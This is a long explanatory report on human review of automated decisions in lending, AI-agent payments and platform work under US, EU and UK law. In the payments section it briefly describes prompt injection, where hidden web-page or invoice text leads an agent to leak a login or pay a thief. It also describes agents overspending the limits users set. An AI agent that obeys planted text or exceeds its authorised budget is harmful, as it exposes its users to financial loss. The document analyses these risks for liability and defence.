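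None of this guidance is binding. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announces that the regulators will ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no rules. Banks may therefore be relying on their own judgement for some time.

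### The European right to a person

The EU's newest rule on the subject is Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225. National laws under it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain human intervention, which consists of three rights:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
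- the chance to put her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Directive lets an applicant ask for a review whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee took a meaningful part in the decision. When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant without delay and, if it used automated processing, inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

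The Directive doesn't replace Article 22, so a lender or credit agency that needed an exception before still needs one.

The Directive generally covers consumer credit up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. The separate directive on mortgages requires lenders to tell refused applicants if the decision was automated, but gives them no comparable right to a review. Someone refused a €3,000 consumer loan can therefore have a stronger claim to human review than someone refused a €300,000 mortgage. The mortgage applicant may still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

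An EU directive also works through national law, so if a government is late in passing the required rules, a consumer generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private lender. The Directive doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, where a person whose loan application is refused by software alone relies on the safeguards in the UK GDPR.

### What counts as an explanation

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much a company must disclose about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The Vienna authorities then declined to enforce that ruling,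 saying the company had already disclosed enough.

The judges ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrets, as SCHUFA had. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A national law normally can't deny the explanation in every case that involves a trade secret.

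This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions covered by Article 22. For consumer loans, the Directive gives applicants a similar right even if a person also read their file. European lenders must therefore be able to explain their models for nearly every consumer loan. American lenders must also give reasons for every refusal, but these can be very short. European lenders have to explain more, though usually only to applicants who ask.

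### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk listing for credit scoring covers only systems that score people, not companies. From December 2027, lenders that use a listed system will have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use, tell applicants that they use it, and provide the human oversight required for all high-risk systems.

The listing excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't cover a tool that compares a payslip with known forgeries, but a vendor can't exempt a model that predicts loan defaults just by renaming it "fraud prevention". If a single score combines the chance of forgery with the chance of missed payments, part of it still evaluates creditworthiness, so the exception would be hard to claim for the whole score.

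The exception can still leave an honest applicant with less protection. Suppose a fraud tool flags her real payslip because her employer changed the layout, and the lender's software rejects her application. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply. The Directive's right to a review may not apply either, because the lender could argue that it never assessed her creditworthiness. Her best argument would be Article 22. An American lender would still have to tell her the actual reason, such as that it couldn't verify her income.

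### One refusal in both systems

A nurse applies to the small-loan company for $6,000 over three years at 12% interest. She earns $3,000 a month, and her credit report lists debt payments of $1,200 a month, which is 40% of her income. She started a job at a new hospital four months ago. The company's model adds up points for four factors and rejects any application that scores below 500. All the figures are invented.

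| Factor | Her figure | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 40% | 85 | 145 | −60 |
| Time in current job | 4 months | 55 | 90 | −35 |
| Savings | $2,000 | 115 | 120 | −5 |
| Credit agency's score | 640 | 155 | 150 | +5 |
| Total | | 410 | 505 | −95 |

The company refuses her, and in the United States it has to pick the principal reasons. One method that the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Here those are her debt-to-income ratio and her length of employment. Regulation B doesn't require the company to tell her that she scored 410 or needed 500.

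The company must also disclose the agency's score of 640 and the key factors behind it, such as her short credit history. She could easily mistake these factors for the reasons she was refused, even though the 640 helped her. This illustrates why the CFPB doesn't accept the key factors behind a credit score as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

The nurse can ask the agency for her report, which lists a car loan of $450 a month that she paid off in the spring. She disputes the entry, and the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate, removes it. Her recorded debt payments fall to $750 a month, or 25% of her income. That earns her 140 points instead of 85 and raises her total to 465, which is still too low for approval.

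Federal law gives her little more. The company doesn't have to reopen her application after the correction, so she may have to apply again. The company has no reviewer, and nobody there has to listen when she explains that she has worked as a nurse for nine years without a break. If she lives in Colorado, she can generally ask for a human review from January 2027, and the company could sensibly explain the model's role in the same letter as the federal notice.

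Suppose she applies in an EU country that has put the Directive into effect, with the same figures in euros. The company tells her that it refused the loan after an automated assessment, that she can have a human assessment, and how to contest the result. She asks for an explanation. A useful explanation would show that debt payments of €750 would have raised her score to 465, and that five years in her job would have added another 45 points.

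She sends a letter confirming that she repaid the car loan, together with her employment records. The Directive doesn't list the documents a reviewer must open, but it requires the assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A proper review would therefore have to consider the letter and the records, and rerunning the model with the old debt figure would not count as one.

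The reviewer can correct the debt figure and then consider whether the applicant's nine years in nursing make her income as secure as five years at one hospital would, which the model can't take into account. If they do, her score would in effect be 510. The new loan would cost about €200 a month and bring her debt payments to €950, a little under a third of her income, so approving it would be defensible.

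The reviewer doesn't have to approve the application. The Directive entitles the applicant to a review, but it forbids the company to lend unless the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay. A reviewer who felt sorry for her but expected her to default would have to refuse.

### Reviewing only the refusals

A lender could let software approve loans alone and have a person review every refusal before it goes out. If the software immediately approves 140 of 200 daily applicants, reviewing the other 60 at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours a day, compared with about 67 hours for all 200. In the EU, a genuine review would also mean the refusals were no longer solely automated, though the lender would still need an exception for its automated approvals.

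The best argument for this arrangement is that a lender discovers a wrongful approval when the payments stop, but never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its data will keep showing that similar applicants don't get loans, so a person reading the file may be the only chance of catching the mistake.

But approval isn't always good for the applicant. Suppose the company offers the nurse the $6,000 at 29% instead of refusing her. If she accepts, she pays nearly $1,900 more in interest over three years than she would have at 12%, and a lender that reviews only refusals would never look at her file. Under the CFPB's published definition, denying the terms she asked for isn't adverse action if she accepts a counteroffer. She may get a notice that her credit report led to worse terms, but not the statement of reasons she would have received after a refusal.

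Wrongly granted loans do harm too. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money, but the borrower can lose her savings and damage her credit record. Fees may also let the lender profit from her before she stops paying. The Directive treats harm to the borrower as a harm in its own right, so it requires an assessment in the consumer's interest. US federal law requires lenders to consider ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards, but has no such general rule for personal loans.

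These objections don't justify reading all 200 files. Refusals deserve the most attention because only reading them reveals their errors, and the lender can cover the rest by sampling. Reading ten randomly chosen approvals a day would add less than three and a half hours, and the lender could also include any loan priced well above what the applicant first asked for. The sample should include loans that borrowers are repaying on time, because an overpriced loan looks like a success in the lender's records if the borrower manages to repay it.

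## Who authorises a payment that an AI agent makes?

The account holder usually authorises a payment that their AI agent makes by giving the agent a budget or access to their account. It is much less clear what they have authorised if the agent overspends or pays a thief, and no US, EU or UK payment rule was written for that case. Mistakes are also harder to undo in payments than in lending, where a reviewer can reverse a wrongful loan refusal weeks later. An instant bank transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, and the money may be gone soon afterwards.

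### Regulation E and the borrowed card

Regulation E limits how much US consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she takes over 60 days to report transfers shown on her statement, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

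Under the CFPB's definition, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer "furnished" her access device (a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account) to someone, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

The exception applies even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The official comment, reprinted in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker. If a woman lends her brother her debit card for $40 of groceries and he buys a $400 television, the bank does not have to reimburse her.

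Suppose she connects an AI agent to her checking account and tells it to spend up to $100 on a birthday present, and it spends $400. One could treat the agent as her tool, in which case she initiated the transfer herself, or treat the company that runs it as the person she gave access to, like the brother. Either way, she bears the $400 unless she can recover it from the shop or that company.

The CFPB states in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a consumer who is tricked into giving out her account details hasn't furnished an access device, and that a bank can't hold her carelessness against her. If hidden text on a web page makes her AI agent reveal her login, and a thief uses it to empty her account, she has a good claim against the bank.

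The text might instead make the agent send the money itself. The bank can then argue that she gave the agent access, and that Regulation E doesn't generally protect people who are deceived into sending money. She could reply that she never gave the thief any authority, but her claim is weaker here, even though she did the same thing in both cases. No court appears to have decided this question.

In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer. This can be difficult because the bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

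Credit cards fall under a different statute, which caps the cardholder's loss at $50. The cap doesn't help much when an agent overspends, because it doesn't cover charges made by anyone with "apparent" authority to use the card.

### The European Union: one amount and one payee

EU law separates consent from authentication. Under the current Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payer can consent in advance to a series of payments. But for most online payments, her bank must also apply *strong customer authentication* (SCA), which means checking at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint).

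For a remote payment, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows the payer, for example, "€84.50 to Murphy Books", and her approval generates a code that is valid only for that payment and stops working if anyone changes the amount or the payee. This *dynamic linking* prevents a thief who intercepts a payment from redirecting it.

The linking requirement also blocks many legitimate agents. A user who says on Monday "book me a hotel in Lisbon when the price drops" doesn't know which hotel the agent will pick or what it will cost, so there is no payee or amount to link. If the agent finds a room at three in the morning on Thursday, the user has to wake up to approve the payment. SCA was designed for payments that people start themselves, as the law firm Pinsent Masons observes in *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, and it works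 poorly for agents that make many purchases.

A customer could give the agent her password and let it read the codes on her phone, but she has a duty to keep those credentials safe. If something went wrong, she might be found grossly negligent and have to bear the whole loss.

A bank can choose to skip SCA for online payments of up to €30 (within a running limit), repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to anyone on a list of trusted recipients that the customer has approved. An agent that reorders the same cat food every month could work within these exemptions, but the hotel agent couldn't.

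Merchants can also use a *merchant-initiated transaction*. When a phone company charges a customer's card each month, the customer isn't there to authenticate the payment, but banks accept it because she agreed to it beforehand. An agent's purchases may seem to fit the same category.

The new Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will replace much of PSD2, would in most cases prevent an agent's purchase from being treated as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) exempt from strong customer authentication (SCA). Berryman (2026) gives two reasons in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*. The customer must give her mandate to the merchant who receives the money, whereas a typical user gives it to her agent. The exemption also covers only payments made without any involvement of the payer, and a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself. She could still give a standing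 mandate to one merchant, authenticating once when she sets it up remotely with her bank involved, but this would not help an agent that is supposed to shop around.

The PSR isn't law yet. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Council voting records cited in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). In early November the text still needed a vote in Parliament, signature and publication. The chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May she would recommend accepting it unamended, so large changes are unlikely. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban expect that firms will have to comply from the first half of 2028, assuming the regulation is published before the end of 2026.

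### What a payment mandate records

Technology companies have tried to solve the evidence problem with *payment mandates*, which are records of what an agent is authorised to buy or pay, up to what amount and until when. One such system, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), produces a cryptographically signed record that a card network or bank can check before paying. AP2 doesn't move the money itself. Its latest release is version 0.2.0, from April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

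The AP2 specification uses two linked documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how they pay for it. Each can be *open*, with conditions still to be met, or *closed*, with everything final (Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*).

If the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this, following AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, which dates from 2025 and uses some older names:

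1. She connects her shopping agent to a digital wallet and gives it a task.
2. The agent puts together a basket with a merchant.
3. The merchant signs the final basket, which commits it to the goods and the price.
4. She looks at the basket on her own device and signs for both the purchase and the payment.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and complete the sale.

This is close to an ordinary online purchase, and dynamic linking poses no special difficulty because she sees the amount and the payee.

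A shopper who will be absent when the agent makes a purchase signs open mandates beforehand. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* describes a shopper who wants to buy a new sneaker from one named shop on release day for less than €250. When the shop releases the shoe, the agent fills in the actual basket and price and completes the purchase. The merchant can check that the basket meets her conditions, and the payment side can check the amount.

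Mastercard's similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, makes the chain of authority explicit. The card issuer vouches for the user's cryptographic key. The user signs with that key to set limits and name the agent that may act within them, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. Each company sees only the information it needs. Mastercard developed the scheme with Google, and in May 2026 both it and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. FIDO's working groups will continue to standardise them, so the details will probably change.

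Suppose the sneaker buyer complains. If the agent paid €270, the records show that the purchase exceeded her limit, and the dispute is over which company should have caught it. If it paid €245 for an orange pair and she hadn't specified a colour, the records favour the shop. If she was present and signed the final basket, she would have to argue that someone else had her phone or that the screen showed her something different. If the shoes never arrive, the mandates hardly matter, because this is an ordinary dispute over undelivered goods.

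A valid signature doesn't show that the user understood what she signed, and a mandate doesn't change who bears the loss by law. An American who paid €270 from her bank account could prove that the agent exceeded her limit and still bear the loss under the comment on Regulation E, as with the borrowed card. Her refund would have to come from a contract. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, by the law firm Ashfords, therefore advises that contracts define who sets and verifies the mandate and when the agent must stop. Without those terms, each company in the chain can blame another.

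In the EU, signing on Monday for "under €250" also doesn't clearly satisfy dynamic linking, which requires a specific amount. However, the rules let a card payer authenticate a block on an exact sum, as hotels often ask, and pay less later. An agent could perhaps use this to buy a specific shoe from a specific shop. But it would block €250 until the release date, and it wouldn't work if the agent hadn't chosen the shop yet.

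### Business payments: dual control and Article 4A

Regulation E protects only consumers. When an American business sends a wire or similar bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, normally determines who bears the loss if the payment was fraudulent.

By default, a bank must refund a payment that a business customer didn't authorise. But most banks agree a *security procedure* with their business customers, such as passwords, a code from a device, or call-backs. If the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it and acted in good faith, the business is generally bound by the payment, even if a thief sent it. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers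 do.

Such a procedure often includes *dual control*, in which one employee prepares a payment and another releases it, each using a separate login. No general law requires dual control, but a company that refuses it can have to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves used a Missouri company's credentials to wire $440,000 abroad. The bank had offered dual control, and the company had declined it in writing. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had to bear the loss.

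A business can also limit payments through its contract with the bank. If the business has instructed the bank in writing not to accept transfers above $10,000 and the bank accepts one for $40,000, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to bind the business. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings doesn't give the business this protection, because the bank never agreed to it.

Of the two parties, an AI agent can be the one that prepares the payment, much as accounting software has for years. Nothing in Article 4A forbids a business from letting software release payments as well, but the bank's agreement is usually written for two authorised users. If an agent works through an employee's login, the bank can't tell it apart from that employee. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that there is no legally recognised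 framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. US statutes on electronic contracts let a program commit its user to a purchase, but they don't apply to payment orders under Article 4A.

The better reason to keep a person as the releaser is that dual control depends on independence. An employee who prepares a payment and can also tell the agent what to release can steal the money alone. Using two agents doesn't help if both read the same invoice, because text that fools one will probably fool the other. An agent can still be a useful third check, for instance by holding payments that look unusual, but it shouldn't replace the second person or the second source of information.

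A business whose agent has been deceived will find it hard to hold the bank responsible, because the order came from the right system with the right credentials. Article 4A excuses a business that can prove the thief had no inside help and didn't get in through its own systems. But a thief who planted instructions in an invoice that the business's agent read arguably did get in through those systems.

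A European business's protection also depends heavily on its contract with its bank, because PSD2 lets them agree to drop several of the protections consumers have, including the rule that the bank must prove a payment was authorised. Payments through dedicated corporate systems can be exempt from strong customer authentication (SCA) if the national regulator is satisfied that the systems are secure enough. This exemption makes agents easier to use in a company than at home, but it also removes the step at which a person would have seen the payee.

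### What financial regulators have said

FINRA (2025), which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its 2026 oversight report. The first risk it lists for AI agents is that they act "without human validation and approval". FINRA also warns that agents may exceed what the user allowed or intended, and that their many steps are hard to audit. Its suggestions for monitoring generative AI include logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

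The report matters to a brokerage that lets an agent move clients' money because the firm already has a duty to supervise its business. It creates no new rules and doesn't tell firms to have a person approve every action. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, a clerk who has paid the same supplier for six years may find it strange when the supplier switches to a bank in another country, even if no rule flags the change.

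The United Kingdom has moved closer to writing rules for payments made by AI agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, said it would consider whether these payments need new regulation (Payment Expert (2026)). In July the finance ministry, HM Treasury, opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which asked what should change in authentication, consent and liability (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*). The consultation closed on 6 October. The government has already committed to moving the strong customer authentication (SCA) rules into the FCA's rulebook (Linklaters), where they will be easier to amend.

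*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that, in the meantime, the FCA expects firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities that would create. The regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible even if another company built the system. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

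So a British bank may apparently refuse such payments for now, though it is unclear for how long. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for retail customers, might effectively oblige banks to accommodate customers who want to pay through agents. The FCA also plans a longer-term framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

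### An invoice with new bank details

An office in Dublin lets an agent spend up to €500 a month reordering paper, toner and coffee. The agent has spent €290 this month when it orders €180 of toner from the usual supplier. The toner arrives, and the emailed invoice has the right logo, order number and amount, but a thief who got into the supplier's mailbox has changed the bank account number.

| Limit | Does it stop the payment? | Why |
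|---|---|---|
| €500 a month | No | The total would be €470 |
| €200 per payment | No | The invoice is for €180 |
| Approved supplier names only | No | The name is correct |
| Invoice must match an order and a delivery | No | The office did order and receive the toner |
| Approved account numbers only, on a list the agent can't edit | Yes | The new number isn't on the list |
| The bank compares the payee's name with the account | Often | It fails if the thief's account has a similar name, or if the agent may ignore a warning |
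| A person approves the supplier and the amount | Probably not | Both are correct |
| A person phones the supplier on a number already on file | Yes | The supplier says it hasn't changed banks |

The limits on amount don't stop this payment, because the amount isn't unusual, but they do cap the loss. The payment leaves €30 in this month's budget, so the thief could take at most that much more this month, and up to €500 next month if nobody has noticed. The office will normally still owe the supplier €180, because paying the thief doesn't settle the debt.

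The list of account numbers works only if the agent can't change it. Many businesses will want the agent to keep supplier records up to date, but an agent that can edit those records will save the new number as the supplier's account, and the payment will then match the list.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number. If it doesn't, the bank warns the payer, who may go ahead anyway. The warning was written for a person, but here the agent receives it, so the office should have any mismatch stop the payment automatically. Businesses can opt out of the check for batches of payments, and the office should confirm that it hasn't done so.

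If the bank failed to make the comparison, it may have to refund the €180. If it gave a warning and the agent carried on, the office bears the loss, because under EU law a bank has generally carried out an order correctly if it pays the account number given. The PSR would extend the comparison to transfers not covered by current law, and RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that banks will have to decline payments that don't match. The PSR's new refund for impersonation wouldn't help the office, since it protects consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank.

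Britain is more generous to small firms, but may not be when a fraudster deceives a firm's AI agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI, gives the hypothetical example of a very small business whose agent pays invoices under £1,000. Hidden text in one invoice tells the agent to use new bank details. The owner could say that the payment was unauthorised, but the bank would answer that she gave the agent authority to pay invoices. She could instead claim under the scheme that has, since October 2024, reimbursed victims of *authorised push payment* fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money. The scheme covers her business, but its definition requires the fraudster to manipulate, deceive or persuade "a consumer", and it is unclear whether deceiving her software counts.

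RUSI also distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose recipients. If a business's written instructions to the agent and to the bank allow only payments to account numbers on file, the business has a much better argument that it never consented to pay the thief. It has almost no such argument if the instructions just say "Pay our invoices up to £1,000".

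### Approving each payment or approving a budget

Authorisation is clearest when the payer approves each payment, because they have seen and agreed to the amount and the payee, as SCA requires. Consent is vaguer when the payer gives the agent a budget. Pinsent Masons points out that a user who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any single purchase, which makes it hard to say which purchases are unauthorised.

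But clear evidence that someone consented to a payment doesn't show that they considered it carefully. People who get frequent prompts start to click through them. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent him repeated login requests until he accepted one. An office manager who has approved thirty-nine correct payments this month is likely to approve the fortieth too, especially if the name and amount look right.

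Frequent checks can even make theft easier. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), a bank had lowered the threshold for its security questions to $1, so customers had to answer them for nearly every transfer. That gave malicious software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers. Thieves took more than $588,000 from Patco's account, and the bank recovered about $243,000. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, partly because of the $1 threshold and partly because the bank hadn't acted when its own system flagged the transfers as risky.

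A budget avoids repeated approval prompts and caps the loss, which a tired approver does not. It does little to prevent errors that stay under the cap, like the toner invoice. Small recurring losses can also go unnoticed, such as an unused subscription that costs €15 a month for three years.

For routine business payments, it is probably best to give the agent a budget it can spend only on payments to known account numbers, and to have a person approve anything else, such as a new payee, a changed account or an unusually large amount. Suppose an office makes 40 payments a month, and two of them are exceptions. At 15 seconds each, approving all 40 takes ten minutes. Spending those ten minutes on only the two exceptions would allow five minutes each, long enough to phone the supplier. A person should still approve every large payment that the office couldn't recover or afford to lose, even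 when the payee is familiar.

Consumers have less room to choose. In the EU, SCA will often require a separate approval for each purchase above the small-payment limits. This is tedious, but it protects a shopper whose agent has picked a fake website, provided she checks the payee's name. An American can give an agent access to her whole checking account with few formalities. It would be wiser to give it a separate account or a prepaid card holding only the month's budget, because the balance then limits her loss however Regulation E is eventually interpreted.

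Whoever sets an agent's budget also has to decide what enforces it. An agent fooled by a false invoice will treat the payment as a routine one to a known supplier, so it can't decide whether the payment is an exception. The payment system or the bank has to make that decision, using records the agent can't edit.

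## Must a person decide who is hired, disciplined or dismissed?

The law is stricter about decisions affecting people who already have work than about those affecting job applicants. In the European Union, a human must make any decision to suspend or remove someone who works through an app such as Uber. Job applicants there have to rely on the general data protection rules on automated decisions. US federal law doesn't require a human to make either kind of decision, but it holds employers liable for discrimination whether a person or software decides.

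### Platform workers in the EU

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The companies behind these apps use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and end contracts. The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) regulates these algorithms.

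Under Article 10(5) of the EU Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A person must therefore approve the action before it takes effect. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Directive has no exceptions for consent or contracts. The rule also protects self-employed workers, which is how platforms usually classify the people who work for them.

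Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. If passengers report at two in the morning that a driver seems drunk, software can alert the night staff, but a person has to suspend the account. The platform must therefore keep someone on duty. This costs money, but not much for a large company, because suspending an account takes a minute and the investigation can follow.

The Directive doesn't define how much thought the human must give the decision. An employee who approved every suspension the software proposed might claim to have "taken" each one. Article 10(2) makes that claim harder to defend, because it requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms also must not dismiss or discipline these employees for doing that job. This protection matters because a reviewer who expects trouble for overturning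 too many suspensions has a good reason to agree with the software. Colorado's detailed definition of a reviewer includes no similar protection.

Article 11 also gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the right to discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

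Read literally, the Directive may require a platform to correct a decision before it has to answer the worker's request for a review. The platform has two weeks from the request to answer it, but only two weeks from the original decision to correct that decision if it infringed the worker's rights. If a driver asks for a review on the tenth day, any correction is due by the fourteenth, ten days before the answer. Article 11 excludes some self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation, while Article 10 has no such exclusion.

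People applying to work through a platform have much less protection than those who already do. Before recruitment starts, the platform must tell them which automated systems it uses, and it may not process certain data, such as data on their emotional state. But Article 10(5) protects only existing accounts and contracts, so it doesn't stop software from rejecting a new courier.

### Four countries met the deadline

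The Directive works through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the Directive. Unions warn in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

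Germany is one of the countries that missed the deadline. Its upper house had urged the government to present a bill in time and also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that a ban on subcontracted riders would help. Subcontracting also complicates human review, because one company may run the software that flags a rider while another dismisses the rider. Under the Directive's preamble, governments should give workers hired through intermediaries the same protection, but can choose how to do so.

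As with the Consumer Credit Directive, people generally can't enforce this Directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it. In the meantime, a worker's main protection against software that decides alone is Article 22 of the GDPR.

### What Uber's staff did

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently removed them.

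Uber told the judges that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that internal protocols required the two to consider other facts besides the software's findings. The team worked in Kraków and, by Uber's account, investigated every case manually. As described, this process is far better than having a clerk confirm 200 scores a day.

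A lower court had found enough human intervention in Uber's decisions to block drivers because two employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The appeal judges looked at what the employees had actually done and concluded that their role had been little more than symbolic. For three of the drivers, Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also produced no examples or figures of cases in which staff had spoken to a blocked driver and based their decision on that conversation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

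The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before removing the account. An interview gives staff information the software didn't have and leaves a record, though it doesn't prove that they kept an open mind. Talking to the worker first is about the easiest way for an employer to show real human involvement.

The other two cases were mainly about explanations. Drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court had already ruled against Ola in 2021, classifying its deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions. On appeal, the judges held that the companies must tell drivers which factors they considered and roughly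 how much each one counted. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not the whole explanation. Uber was slow to comply, and a court imposed a €584,000 penalty in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

The Amsterdam judges limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the judges' reading, if Uber added a careful reviewer, it would no longer have to explain the software's part to the driver. For platform workers, Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive closes this gap by also covering decisions that software only supported.

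In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over decisions in which it found no human involvement. Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers. Uber says it will appeal. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Under the Directive, a human will have to decide even on brief suspensions, which still stop drivers from earning.

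### Employment tools on the AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act's high-risk list covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It includes systems intended to:

- target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates;
- make decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal;
- allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits;
- monitor and evaluate how people perform at work.

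Software that assigns shifts according to the hours staff say they are free is probably not on the list of high-risk uses. If it gives the best shifts to the fastest workers, it is on the list because it allocates tasks based on behaviour. In recruitment, even a tool that only extracts data from CVs can be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines if it supplies that data to a system that ranks candidates.

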